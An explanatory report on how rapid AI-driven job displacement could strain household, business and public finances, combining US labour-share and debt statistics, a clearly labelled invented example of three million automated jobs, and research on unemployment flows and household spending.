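# Macroeconomic stability under rapid labour displacement: how mass automation could strain firms' and governments' finances

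## How wages support spending, taxes and debt

Displacement is the loss of paid work because a machine or an AI system now does the task. Economies have absorbed a great deal of it over two centuries, largely through reinstatement, the creation of new tasks and jobs for people. Labour displacement is rapid when it outpaces reinstatement for some years. Wage income then falls while the economy's capacity to produce rises. Goods and services could become cheaper and more plentiful, but sales could also fall, because the people who lost their wages were also customers, borrowers and taxpayers.

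Economists and officials have begun to treat rapid labour displacement as a question of macroeconomic stability, meaning whether total spending keeps up with what the economy can make and whether households, firms and governments can keep paying what they owe. In December 2025 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) brought together about 50 of its own staff and outside economists and AI experts to consider two five-year paths of AI adoption, one slow and uneven, the other fast. Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, report that participants expected higher output on both paths. On the fast path, they also expected large job losses to weaken household finances and put pressure on banks that lend heavily to consumers. Participants reached these judgements in group discussion, assuming no new government policies.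 A 2026 slump scenario from the investment research firm Citrini Research also drew attention, a sign of growing public concern.

### The circular flow

Firms pay wages to households, which spend most of the money. Firms receive that spending as revenue and use it to pay the next month's wages. Economists call this loop the circular flow of income. Governments also take income and payroll taxes from wages, usually before the worker receives the money, and lenders collect monthly payments on mortgages, car loans and student loans. Most of this money also returns to the loop, because governments pay salaries and pensions and lenders make new loans.

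Households save some of their income and spend some of it on imports, so not all of it returns directly to domestic firms as sales. Saving does not reduce sales if somebody else borrows the money and spends it, for example on a factory or a data centre. If nobody does, firms sell less than they paid out in incomes.

When a firm replaces an employee with AI, the money it spent on that employee's wage goes to the AI supplier, to the firm's owners as profit, or to its customers as lower prices. At this first step, total income is unchanged and only the recipients differ. Total spending may still change, depending on each household's marginal propensity to consume, which is the share of an extra or lost dollar of income by which it changes its spending. This share tends to be high for families with little savings and low for owners, meaning people whose income comes mainly from profits, dividends,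 interest, rent or rising asset prices.

Aggregate demand is total spending on an economy's output by households, firms, government and foreigners. Potential output is what the economy would produce if everyone who wanted work had it. Automation raises potential output because the firm still makes what it made before, while the dismissed worker, who still wants a job, could make something else. But that extra output is produced only if someone is willing to buy it. Workers and equipment stand idle when aggregate demand falls short of potential output, and prices rise when demand exceeds it. The participants in the IMF exercise could not tell whether AI would raise or lower prices. They expected more supply and weaker household consumption to pull prices down, but a surge of investment to push them up.

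Automatic stabilisers soften a fall in demand without any new law. Taxes fall when incomes fall, and benefit payments rise when people lose their jobs. This protects household spending by moving part of the loss onto the public budget. Legislators designed unemployment benefits for people between jobs, and in most US states regular benefits last at most 26 weeks. Barhoumi and colleagues warn that social insurance tied to employment could become less effective if the link between work and income weakens.

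### The size of the flows

The labour share is the part of national income that workers receive as pay; the rest, the capital share, goes to owners. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) put the US labour share at 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since its series began in 1947. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) reports a November speech in which Federal Reserve official Michael Barr said that the share had stayed between 60 and 65 percent after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001.

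A second official measure, employees' pay and benefits as a percentage of gross domestic income, is lower. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) cites the Commerce Department for this figure and adds that 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which it is below half. Corporate profits reached a record share at the same time, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure covers nonfarm business, which makes up about 76 percent of gross domestic product (GDP), according to the technical notes to its *Productivity and Costs* (2026). It excludes government, non-profit institutions and owner-occupied housing, and it includes an estimate for the self-employed, which assumes that they earn the same per hour as employees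 in their sector. The levels of the two measures are therefore not comparable, though both are at record lows. Owners cannot spend all the income outside the labour share, since part of it only replaces worn-out buildings and machines.

It would be a mistake to read the record low as the mark of AI. The labour share can be written as a fraction:

labour share = hourly pay ÷ (output per hour × price of output)

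The labour share falls whenever output per hour and prices together grow faster than hourly pay. In the Bureau's preliminary figures for the business sector, hourly pay rose 3.6 percent over the year to the second quarter of 2026, while output per hour rose 2.1 percent and the price of output rose 4.7 percent. Together, these changes lowered the share by about 3 percent, or somewhat under two percentage points. Pay rose more slowly than prices alone, so the share would have fallen even with no gain in output per hour. Hours worked rose 0.4 percent, which is hard to reconcile with mass displacement so far. *The Post-COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Liberty Street Economics, 2026) compares the latest fall with earlier ones. It finds that the share moved with the business cycle much as before, and that shifts of activity within the economy contributed to the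 fall about as much as they used to.

Household spending is the largest part of demand. In the United States, it ran at an annual rate of $22.3 trillion in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Personal Consumption Expenditures* (2026). EconoTimes' *Corporate Earnings Rise to 13.37% of U.S. GDP* (2026) puts corporate earnings in that quarter at $4.42 trillion, or 13.37 percent of GDP, which implies a GDP of about $33 trillion. Household spending was therefore about two-thirds of GDP. In China, which is at the low end among large economies, official accounts have put household consumption near 40 percent of GDP in recent years, and investment is far more important. If households in both countries cut their spending by a tenth, demand would fall directly by nearly 7 percent of GDP in the United States and about 4 percent in China.

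American households also save little, just 4.1 percent of their disposable income (income after taxes, including benefits) in October 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Personal Income and Outlays, October 2026* (2026). This is an average over all households and all income, so it doesn't show how much spending changes when income rises or falls by a dollar (the marginal propensity to consume). A family that spends 96 cents of its average dollar may cut spending by much less than 96 cents when it loses a dollar, because it can draw on savings, borrow, or rely on a second earner.

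Household debt stood at $18.8 trillion in the second quarter of 2026, according to the New York Fed's *Household Debt Balances Decreased Slightly; Credit Card Delinquency Transition Rates Remained Steady* (2026). That is a little over three-quarters of a year's disposable income. Most of it is mortgage debt, which came to $13.17 trillion at the end of 2025, when the total was also $18.8 trillion, as ABA Banking Journal's *New York Fed* (2026) reported. Student loans are much smaller, at $1.65 trillion, but borrowers were already at least 90 days behind on 10.6 percent of that balance in mid-2026, according to the New York Fed's *Quarterly Report on Household Debt and Credit* (2026).

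### Payments fixed in advance

A bank decides how much to lend on a house by looking at the borrower's current wage, and the borrower then owes the same instalment for up to thirty years. Companies sign ten-year office leases and sell fixed-interest bonds because they expect a certain revenue. City councils hire staff and promise pensions based on tax forecasts. These payments do not shrink when the income that funds them falls, which is the main reason a sudden fall in wages differs from a gradual one of the same size.

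A worker who earns $100,000 might keep $70,000 after tax and pay $28,000 a year on a mortgage and a car loan. If the pay shrinks by 2 percent a year, the household has $1,400 less to spend after the first year and can adjust by delaying a purchase such as a new sofa. After ten years, its take-home pay is about 18 percent lower. By then it has probably paid off the car and may have moved somewhere cheaper, while younger people entering the trade have taken out smaller mortgages or chosen another trade. If the job instead disappears in a single month and the household receives only $15,000 a year in benefits, its income is $13,000 less than its annual loan payments, with nothing left for food.

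A household that is temporarily short of cash cannot pay an instalment on the day it is due, but has enough assets or future income to repay its debt. A loan, a payment holiday or a few months of benefits can solve this problem. An insolvent household owes more than its assets and future income can repay, so further lending only adds to its debt. The same distinction applies to companies and governments. It matters for policy because a central bank can lend to those who are short of cash but cannot restore income that has been permanently lost.

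Job displacement makes it harder to tell a cash shortage from insolvency, because insolvency depends partly on future income. In an ordinary recession, a laid-off accountant can expect to work as an accountant again, so a lender has reason to wait. If AI now does the accounts, the accountant's expected earnings have also fallen, perhaps permanently, and what looks like a cash shortage in the first month may be insolvency. Nobody can be sure which it is until the person finds new work or fails to.

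The past quarter-century is the best evidence that an economy can withstand a gradual fall in labour's share of income. The US labour share fell from above 60 percent to below 53 percent, while consumption stayed around two-thirds of GDP. This evidence is imperfect because borrowing funded part of that spending before the 2008 financial crisis. Still, households, lenders and legislators had about 25 years to adjust.

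On the fast path in the IMF exercise, they would have perhaps five. Barhoumi and colleagues describe gradual but persistent pressure on public finances when adoption is slow, and a risk that fast adoption outpaces the ability of labour markets, tax systems and bank supervisors to adapt. They also point out that losses fall mainly on existing workers and borrowers, while gains go mostly to new firms and firms that use AI heavily. Most of the new income therefore goes to people other than those who owe the existing debts.

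### Three million automated jobs

The following example is invented, and its figures stay the same throughout. Within one year, US employers automate three million jobs that paid $100,000 each, and the workers find no other job that year. The employers save $300 billion in wages and pay AI suppliers $90 billion to do the work. If prices and sales do not change, the employers keep the remaining $210 billion as extra profit.

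| | Per job | Three million jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Wages lost | $100,000 | $300 billion |
| Paid to AI suppliers | $30,000 | $90 billion |
| Rise in employers' profits | $70,000 | $210 billion |
| Unemployment benefits paid | $15,000 | $45 billion |

Government taxes wages at 30 percent and profits at 20 percent, and does not tax the benefits. When their disposable income changes by a dollar, workers change their spending by 60 cents and owners by 10 cents. All of the employers' after-tax profit counts as owners' disposable income, although real companies keep part of it.

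These are round numbers for arithmetic, not estimates of how many jobs AI will replace, what it will cost, or how people will react. Their size is plausible for a $33 trillion economy. The lost wages equal about 0.9 percent of GDP and a little under 2 percent of all employee pay. The extra profit is close to what US companies added in one recent quarter. Profits from current production rose by $206 billion at an annual rate in the third quarter of 2026, after a rise of $384 billion in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026).

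The assumption that prices and sales do not change is the least likely to hold. Three million households with less money will buy less, both from their former employers and from other firms, and rivals with the same AI may cut their prices. Either would reduce the $210 billion. The effect of the $90 billion on spending and taxes is also uncertain, because the suppliers will pass some of it on to chipmakers, power companies and their own staff, in the United States or abroad, and each of these spends and pays tax differently.

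## How fast jobs must disappear for total wages to fall

Total wages equal hours worked multiplied by average hourly pay, and in most years both rise. Over the year to mid-2026, hourly pay in US business grew by 3.6 percent and hours by 0.4 percent, so total pay grew by about 4 percent. At that rate, pay across the whole economy would rise by roughly $650 billion a year. Automating three million jobs, as in the running example, removes $300 billion in pay, which would nearly halve this growth but leave total pay higher than the year before. To stop the growth, employers would have to automate about 6.5 million such jobs in one year, with none of the workers finding other work.

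After inflation, the threshold is much lower, because business prices were already rising slightly faster than total pay. Pay rates matter as much as the number of jobs. If competition from displaced workers for the remaining jobs slows average pay growth by one percentage point, total wages would be about $160 billion lower, equal to more than half the loss in the example. Slower growth in total pay also causes problems for lenders and tax forecasters who counted on 4 percent, long before total pay falls.

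### Unemployment as a flow

People enter and leave unemployment every month. The separation rate, s, is the share of employed people who become unemployed in a given month. The job-finding rate, f, is the share of unemployed people who find work in that month. If u is the unemployment rate, then s × (1 − u) of the labour force enters unemployment each month and f × u leaves it. The rate stops changing when the two flows are equal:

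s × (1 − u) = f × u, and therefore u = s ÷ (s + f)

*How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026) uses a monthly job-finding rate of 24 percent for the United States. If 1 percent of employed workers leave or lose their jobs each month, a rate chosen here for round numbers, the steady unemployment rate is 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.24), or 4 percent. In a labour force of 170 million, about the size of the American one, that is 6.8 million people.

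| | Separation rate | Job-finding rate | Steady unemployment rate | People entering unemployment each month | Average time to find work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.0% | 24% | 4.0% | 1.6 million | 4.2 months |
| More layoffs | 1.5% | 24% | 5.9% | 2.4 million | 4.2 months |
| Slower hiring | 1.0% | 16% | 5.9% | 1.6 million | 6.3 months |

Cutting the job-finding rate by a third raises unemployment as much as a 50 percent increase in separations does, even though layoffs don't increase. Unemployment rises gradually, reaching 4.3 percent after one month of slower hiring, 4.8 percent after three and 5.7 percent after a year. Employers can also shrink their workforces without layoffs by not replacing people who resign or retire.

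In the running example, automation adds 250,000 people a month to the 1.6 million who would have become unemployed anyway. If these displaced workers find jobs at the usual rate, unemployment settles near 4.6 percent, with about one million more people out of work than before. If none of them finds a job that year, as the example assumes, unemployment reaches 5.8 percent, with three million more people out of work.

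The formula omits people who give up looking for work. In Meng and Chen's figures, 45 percent of unemployed people leave unemployment each month, 24 percent by finding a job and 21 percent by ending their search. A graduate who goes back to university and a 60-year-old who retires early have lost wages, but neither counts as unemployed. Employment and total pay are therefore better measures of lost wage income than the unemployment rate.

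### Why new work may arrive later

Like reinstatement, lower prices can offset displacement by creating work, sometimes in the same occupation AI has entered. If AI halves the time a lawyer needs for a contract and clients then order three times as many contracts, lawyers' total hours rise by half. Customers who pay less for contracts can also spend the savings elsewhere, which creates demand in other trades.

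Carpena and Galle (2026), in *The Labor Market Impact of Occupation-Specific Technical Change*, model when these offsets win. In the simplest version of their model, when technology makes one occupation's output cheaper, its wage relative to other occupations changes as follows:

change in relative wage = (σ − ψ) ÷ (σ + κ − 1) × change in relative cost

Here σ measures how easily machines replace workers, ψ how strongly customers respond to a lower price, and κ how easily workers change occupation. If σ is 2, ψ is 1 and κ is 2, a 10 percent fall in cost lowers the occupation's relative wage by about 3.3 percent. If customers respond more strongly, so that ψ is 3, the same fall raises it by 3.3 percent. A higher κ shrinks the effect in either direction, because workers move until wages are closer together.

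When Carpena and Galle apply a fuller version to large language models, real income rises by 8.7 percent, and a higher employment rate accounts for about 30 percent of that gain. Real wages rise in every occupation, though least for scientific technicians and administrative staff. This is a serious argument against assuming that automation must lower total wages. But Carpena and Galle compare the economy before and after it has adjusted, without estimating how long the adjustment takes. They also assume that someone buys everything the economy can produce.

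An employer can stop hiring within weeks of finding that AI does the work. But before the offsets take effect, competitors have to force prices down, customers have to find uses for the cheaper product, and new firms need money and trained staff. *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (Fan, 2025) also finds that AI tends to affect occupations that need similar skills, which makes it harder for workers to move to safer jobs. For example, a data analyst could most easily move into market research or financial analysis, but AI threatens that work just as much.

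Fan sorts 306 US occupations by the cognitive, manual and interpersonal skills they require, and uses changes between 1980 and 2010 to estimate how readily workers move between them. Changing occupation recovered only about 20 percent of the wages that workers lost to earlier automation. Fan estimates that when automation spread gradually after 1985, shifts of employment between occupations absorbed two-thirds of the change in demand for labour. In a scenario where AI reaches the same scale by 2030, these shifts at first absorb less than a third, and wages fall sharply. The scenario relies on ChatGPT's ratings of which tasks AI can do, so its timing is more useful as a comparison than as a forecast.

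### What displaced workers lose

Most displaced workers eventually find another job, usually at lower pay. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1992) used quarterly earnings from 1974 to 1986 for Pennsylvania workers who had been with the same employer for at least six years. It compared workers who left between 1980 and 1986 with those who stayed, allowing for age, sex, the state of the economy and each worker's usual earnings. To separate layoffs from resignations and dismissals for poor work, it looked at firms whose employment had fallen more than 30 percent below its late-1970s peak.

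These workers' earnings began to fall below expected levels about three years before they left their firms. Six years after they left, the shortfall still equalled 25 percent of their former pay, and it had shown little sign of narrowing after the third year. People who left healthier firms caught up within three to five years. Manufacturing workers who found another manufacturing job lost about a fifth of their earnings, while those who had to leave the sector lost 38 percent. The sample includes only people with some earnings in every calendar year, so it excludes those who never worked again.

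Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, used national Social Security records from 1974 to 2008 to study men aged 50 or younger who had at least three years in their job and lost it in a mass layoff at a firm with 50 or more employees. In the first year, these men's earnings fell 25 percent relative to those of similar men who kept their jobs if the layoff came during an expansion, and 39 percent if it came during a recession. Ten to twenty years later, the gap was still about 10 percent for men laid off in an expansion and 15 to 20 percent for those laid off in a recession.

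Davis and von Wachter then added up twenty years of losses, discounting future losses at 5 percent a year. Men lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their former earnings if national unemployment was below 6 percent when they lost their jobs, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 percent. For three million workers who had each earned $100,000 a year, the losses would total $420 billion in a strong labour market and $840 billion in a weak one. The 2.8-year estimate is based on about two years in the early 1980s, although losses also rose with unemployment across years when unemployment was lower.

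Losing a job reduces a worker's earnings more when many others lose theirs at the same time. More applicants compete for each vacancy, and employers can ask for more experience. People who cannot afford to wait take worse jobs and recover slowly. Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury (2018), in *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses*, found that workers displaced in Washington State during the Great Recession lost earnings mainly because their hourly wages fell and were slow to recover. Only 17 percent of the loss came from leaving an employer that paid better than others. In Pennsylvania, Jacobson and colleagues estimated that average long-term losses would have been 30 percent smaller if the whole state had had a labour market as strong as Philadelphia's.

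It is unclear which of these figures applies to AI. The lower estimates may apply if AI displaces workers while the rest of the economy is hiring. But past layoffs mostly left the occupation intact, and an accountant whose skills have lost their value everywhere could fare worse than a steelworker whose mill closed.

The running example is harsh by historical standards. If three million displaced workers lost 25 to 39 percent of their pay in the first year, the historical range, their losses would total $75 billion to $117 billion, well short of the example's $300 billion. Employers would then have to displace some 17 to 26 million people in a year to cancel $650 billion of pay growth, although layoffs on that scale would surely push each worker's loss above the historical range.

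### The evidence in late 2026

Nothing close to this has happened, though there are signs of weaker hiring in office work. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, describe a November report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, which former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded. The report found that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. White-collar employment stood at about 31.9 million, 1.5 million lower than if it had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019.

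The report attributes the gap to people employers never hired, which corresponds to the "slower hiring" row in the table above. Its researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed. The 1.5 million figure depends on the assumption that white-collar work would otherwise have kept growing at its old pace.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analysed monthly data from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees, up to June 2026. They found no widespread displacement. Since November 2022, employment had grown by 6 percent overall and by about 4 percent in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI, meaning those with the most tasks that language models could do or speed up.

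Workers aged 22 to 25 were the exception. Their employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. This left their employment in the exposed occupations 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. The decline came from employers hiring fewer young people; the rate at which young workers left their jobs fell. Base pay changed little. This age group makes up less than a tenth of the sample, so the effect on total wages is small so far.

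Researchers still disagree about how much of the gap AI caused. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the difference between the most and least exposed fifths shrinks from about 18 percentage points to 9. Something else may be hurting young graduates, or AI may mainly affect graduate jobs. Some of the gap opened before ChatGPT was released, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. Meng and Chen note that similar relative declines occurred around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009.

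But the gap kept widening through mid-2026, well after interest rates had peaked. The declines are also concentrated where people use AI to do tasks outright rather than to assist with them. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), an earlier note by the same three economists, argues that interest rates poorly explain the drop in entry-level hiring. Meng and Chen also cite Tucker (2026), which found a 12.4 percent relative decline among 22- to 24-year-olds and attributed up to a quarter of it to monetary policy.

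Denmark allows a more direct comparison, because the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard have data on which workplaces encourage staff to use AI. According to Meng and Chen, the Danish decline in early-career employment is not concentrated in those workplaces, which is evidence against AI being the main cause.

### What a null result rules out

Most studies that compare occupations more and less exposed to AI find no clear difference in employment. AI may have displaced few people, or the estimates may be too imprecise to detect the displacement. Meng and Chen set out to measure how much displacement could have occurred despite these null results.

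Meng and Chen start from how much people use AI. In surveys from late 2024 to mid-2026, American workers aged 18 to 64 used generative AI for 4.1 to 6.3 percent of their working time and reported saving 1.4 to 2.2 percent of their hours. Each hour of AI use saved roughly 0.36 hours. If employers turned all the saved time into job cuts, an occupation that did 10 percent of its work with AI would lose about 3.6 percent of its jobs. Meng and Chen call this full conversion and use 0.36 as its benchmark.

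Meng and Chen use employment data from the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey, to re-estimate a comparison of occupations first made by the Budget Lab, a research centre at Yale. Between early 2022 and early 2026, employment grew about 1 percent more in the exposed occupations than in the others, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 5 percent less to nearly 8 percent more. At the pessimistic end, an occupation that did 10 percent of its work with AI could have lost about 3.9 percent of its jobs, which gives an upper bound of 0.39 percent of jobs lost for each 1 percent of work done with AI. This is above the benchmark of 0.36, so the data cannot rule out full conversion. A second comparison gives a bound of 0.45 against a benchmark of 0.35.

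If all the reported savings became job cuts, roughly 2.3 to 3.6 million jobs would disappear from a workforce of about 163 million. US data therefore cannot rule out a loss as large as the one in the running example, spread over several years. But they are not evidence that it occurred, since the central estimate is slightly in the opposite direction.

The difference between 0.39 and 0.36 is also small. Meng and Chen assume that AI hours rise in proportion to an occupation's exposure and that every occupation responds in the same way, and they made several choices after seeing the results. In one variant, the results seemed to rule out full conversion until they ran more simulations. They calculate a tighter limit from the Danish data. If people whose employers persuade them to use AI save as much time as the average user, job losses among young workers could have matched at most about a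 third of the time saved.

Null results will become more informative as people use AI more. If AI's share of work hours doubled and the employment estimate stayed just as imprecise, the bound would fall from 0.39 to about 0.20, well below full conversion. However, the survey of hours asks employed people about their own use, so it misses work that AI agents do with no employee involved, which is the use most likely to replace a job.

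### Fast and slow forecasts

Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026), in *Workforce in motion*, a report from the consultancy McKinsey, expect a slow transition. They estimate that 11 million US workers in shrinking occupations (range 6 to 16 million) may have to change jobs over the next decade. They also estimate that the economy could create more jobs than automation replaces. Eleven million over ten years is about 92,000 people a month, or 6 percent of the 1.6 million who become unemployed each month in the example above. More than 70 percent of the shrinking employment is in the lower-paid two-fifths of jobs, so the wages at risk would be well below $100,000 per job.

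On the fast path the IMF's experts considered, large job losses arrive within five years. Employers in the running example would displace the same 11 million people in less than four years. Retraining then becomes a much tighter constraint. Ramírez and colleagues estimate that only about one in seven workers who have to move could do so with little or no retraining, and that about 85 percent of growing jobs require a credential or certificate. A three-year nursing qualification fits easily into a ten-year transition but would take up most of a four-year one.

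## From lost wages to lower household spending

When a worker loses their job, household spending falls by less than the lost salary. In the running example, a worker who loses a $100,000 salary no longer pays $30,000 in tax and receives $15,000 in unemployment benefits, so disposable income falls by $55,000. With a marginal propensity to consume of 0.6, the household spends $33,000 less and covers the other $22,000 by saving less, drawing on its savings or borrowing.

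| | Per worker | Three million workers |
|---|---|---|
| Wages lost | $100,000 | $300 billion |
| Tax no longer due | $30,000 | $90 billion |
| Unemployment benefits | $15,000 | $45 billion |
| Fall in disposable income | $55,000 | $165 billion |
| Fall in spending | $33,000 | $99 billion |
| Covered by savings or borrowing | $22,000 | $66 billion |

The public budget absorbs 45 percent of the lost wages. Savings and borrowing absorb another 22 percent, and the businesses where these households used to shop absorb the remaining 33 percent. The $99 billion is about 0.4 percent of annual US household spending.

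Of these cushions, the tax saving lasts as long as the wage is missing, but benefits, savings and credit eventually run out. The worker described earlier has $37,000 a year to live on, with $15,000 from benefits and $22,000 from savings or new debt. Mortgage and car payments take $28,000 of that, leaving $9,000 for everything else, down from $42,000. Many people in that position would stop making loan payments before they stopped buying food, which protects sales for a while at the lender's expense.

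### Spending before and after benefits end

Ganong and Noel (2019), in *Consumer Spending During Unemployment*, followed about 182,000 households that banked with JPMorgan Chase and received unemployment benefits by direct deposit between January 2014 and June 2016. They tracked monthly card payments, cash withdrawals and electronic payments, focusing on nondurable goods and services such as groceries, fuel and haircuts. To adjust for inflation and seasonal swings, they measured changes against households in months when they had work.

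In states that paid unemployment benefits for six months, recipients' spending fell by 6 percent when they became unemployed and by less than 1 percent a month while benefits lasted. It dropped by 12 percent when benefits ended, more than in all the earlier months combined. People cut back on groceries and medical co-payments as well as on treats, and spending was still down five months later.

The second drop is surprising because recipients could see that their benefits would end and save in advance, even if no bank would lend to them. Ganong and Noel could match the pattern only with a model in which about a third of households whose benefits run out give the future very little weight. In New Jersey, where many people received their last pay cheque and first benefit payment in the same week, spending rose briefly with the extra money, although income was about to fall. In Florida, where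 benefits replaced less of people's income and lasted only four months, spending fell further at the start and dropped again when benefits ended.

Sales could therefore fall most sharply about half a year after a wave of layoffs. Households with few liquid assets (cash and anything quickly turned into cash) cut their spending most. The median household in the study had $1,250 in its current account and, by a rough estimate, $4,000 in total liquid assets. Someone who earned $100,000 would probably have more, but benefits would replace a smaller share of their salary because states cap the weekly payment. If the $15,000 in the running example arrives over six months, it replaces 30 percent of pay, compared with a typical 45 percent under state rules.

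The running example is also harsher than the bank data because a $33,000 cut is nearly half of the worker's former take-home pay, while the falls in the study add up to roughly a fifth of spending. Many of those households still had a second earner or other income, so they lost a smaller part of their budget.

### How much of a lost dollar comes out of spending

*The Matching Multiplier and the Amplification of Recessions* (Patterson, 2020) used a long-running US household survey to compare people who lost their jobs with people who kept them. On average, households cut spending by about 50 cents for each dollar of lost earnings. The cut was larger for young, Black and low-paid workers, who tend to have less money in the bank. Patterson notes that a similar comparison using the JPMorgan data gives about 40 cents.

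These figures are per dollar of earnings, before benefits and lower taxes offset part of the loss. The comparable figure in the running example is 33 cents ($99 billion divided by $300 billion), so the assumed 60 cents per dollar of disposable income is less extreme than it looks. Applying Patterson's average to the whole $300 billion would give a cut of $150 billion. A lower figure than Patterson's is reasonable for people earning $100,000, who can usually draw on more savings.

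Most other estimates come from windfalls such as tax rebates. *Five Facts about MPCs* (Boehm, Fize and Jaravel, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which people spent 23 percent of a cash-like transfer within a month, but 61 percent when the money came on a card whose balance expired after three weeks. Even people with plenty of liquid savings spent a good deal of the money. But spending from a small windfall is a poor guide to how people respond to losing a career. A household can cover one bad month from its savings, but if its income has fallen for good, it eventually has to cut spending by nearly the full amount. If AI makes an occupation's skills obsolete, the propensity to consume could therefore be higher than in an ordinary layoff, once people accept that their old salary is not coming back.

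### Fear among people who still have jobs

People who expect to lose their jobs have a reason to save while they can. Economists call this precautionary saving. Because the employed greatly outnumber the unemployed, a small cut in their spending can exceed the cuts made by people who have lost their jobs. If all American households spent 0.5 percent less, annual sales would fall by about $110 billion, more than the $99 billion in the running example.

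Coibion, Georgarakos and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Macroeconomic Uncertainty on Household Spending*, ran a randomised trial with about 10,000 households in the six largest euro area economies. In September 2020 they gave some households professional forecasts of economic growth, information about how widely the forecasts differed, or both. The information made people less uncertain on average, and they spent 0.5 to 0.8 percent more than households that received no information. Greater uncertainty about growth reduced spending for several months even with expected growth held constant, especially among people who worked in riskier sectors. However, the trial changed people's views of the economy rather than of their own jobs.

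Evidence is mixed on whether people spend less when their own jobs are at risk. *Spending Cut When Job Threats Rise*, from the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College, describes work by Michael Hurd and Susann Rohwedder of the RAND research institute. They estimated that when a worker's perceived chance of losing their job rose by 10 percentage points, discretionary spending fell by about 2 percent within a month. Restaurant meals, clothes and entertainment were among the first things people cut. *Impact of Occupational Unemployment Risk on Household Spending*, a Boston Fed study, found no large change in spending when unemployment risk rose in a worker's occupation, even during the Great Recession, although its estimates are too imprecise to exclude a small one. Both results could hold if people judge their own prospects by what happens at their workplace and pay little attention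 to their occupation as a whole.

The only direct evidence on AI points the other way. The Boston Fed's *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers’ Expectations* (2026) uses surveys from December 2024 and December 2025. Workers who feared losing their jobs to AI were about 8 percentage points more likely than others to expect to save a smaller share of their earnings in the coming year. They may already have been short of money, or may have expected to be living on their savings within the year. The question was about plans, and investing was a separate category from saving, so workers who expected to save less would not necessarily spend more.

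About 10 percent of the workers in the 2025 survey feared losing their own job to AI, while 60 percent expected layoffs or falling employment in their industry. Quartz (2026) reports that fear of higher unemployment has been rising among higher-income Americans, a reversal of the usual pattern. These households can cut more spending before they reach necessities.

### Whose pay disappears

The effect on sales depends on who loses income as well as how much they lose. Suppose half of all pay goes to workers who cut spending by 70 cents for each dollar they lose, and half to workers who cut it by 30 cents. If both groups lose the same amount, spending falls by an average of 50 cents per dollar of lost pay. The average rises to 60 cents if three-quarters of the losses fall on the first group and drops to 40 cents if three-quarters fall on the second.

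In past recessions, the losses fell disproportionately on workers who cut their spending most when their income drops. Patterson combined the survey estimates with earnings records for tens of millions of workers in 23 states between 1995 and 2011, and found that the groups with the highest propensities to consume also had the earnings most sensitive to the business cycle. In the published version, Patterson (2023) calculates that this pattern raises the economy's overall propensity to consume by 20 percent, compared with an economy where everyone's earnings are equally exposed to the cycle.

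AI could reverse this. *AI Adoption and Inequality*, an IMF study by Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli (2025), examined 28,588 British employees. It ranked occupations by how readily AI could do their tasks and counted the highest-ranked ones, covering 30 percent of all hours worked, as exposed. More than 60 percent of workers in the top income tenth worked in exposed occupations, compared with fewer than 20 percent in the bottom tenth. Exposure to earlier automation of routine tasks was higher in the bottom tenth than in the top.

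Rockall and colleagues then simulated AI adoption up to 2048, assuming that it raised the capital share as much as automation did between 1980 and 2014. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, where everyone has the same, to 100, where one person has everything. The wage Gini fell by 1.73 points because well-paid workers lost tasks to AI while higher productivity raised low wages. The wealth Gini rose by 7.18 points because the same well-paid people owned most of the shares and other assets that gained. When the simulation let AI make some workers more productive as well as replace them, the wage Gini fell by only 0.22 points.

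In their model, workers lose tasks and some pay but never their jobs, so it cannot be used to estimate how far spending would fall in a wave of layoffs. It does suggest that much of the income would move from well-paid employees to owners, whose propensity to consume is even lower. Spending would then fall by less per dollar of lost wages than in an ordinary recession, but it would still fall unless owners' extra spending and investment offset the drop.

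The reversal may not be complete. The clearest employment losses so far, in payroll data from Brynjolfsson and colleagues, are among workers aged 22 to 25, who have little pay to lose but tend to spend most of it. High earners can also have a high propensity to consume. In the model of automation in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026), the households that cut spending sharply are those close to their borrowing limit. A lawyer with a large mortgage and little cash can be as close to that limit as a shop assistant. A partner's income also offers less protection, since Rockall and colleagues found that people in exposed jobs tend to live with partners whose jobs are also exposed.

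### How much the top tenth spends

Even small cutbacks by high earners can matter for sales because this group accounts for a disproportionate share of consumer spending, though estimates of that share vary widely. In the best-known estimate, Mark Zandi, chief economist at Moody's Analytics, attributed 49.2 percent of consumer spending in the second quarter of 2025 to the top tenth of Americans by income, according to Bloomberg's *Top 10% of Earners Drive a Growing Share of US Consumer Spending* (2025). Moody's later changed its method to account for taxes, and its figure for the whole of 2025 was 45.8 percent, according to a column carried by Advisor Perspectives (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics' household survey gives 22.9 percent for 2024.

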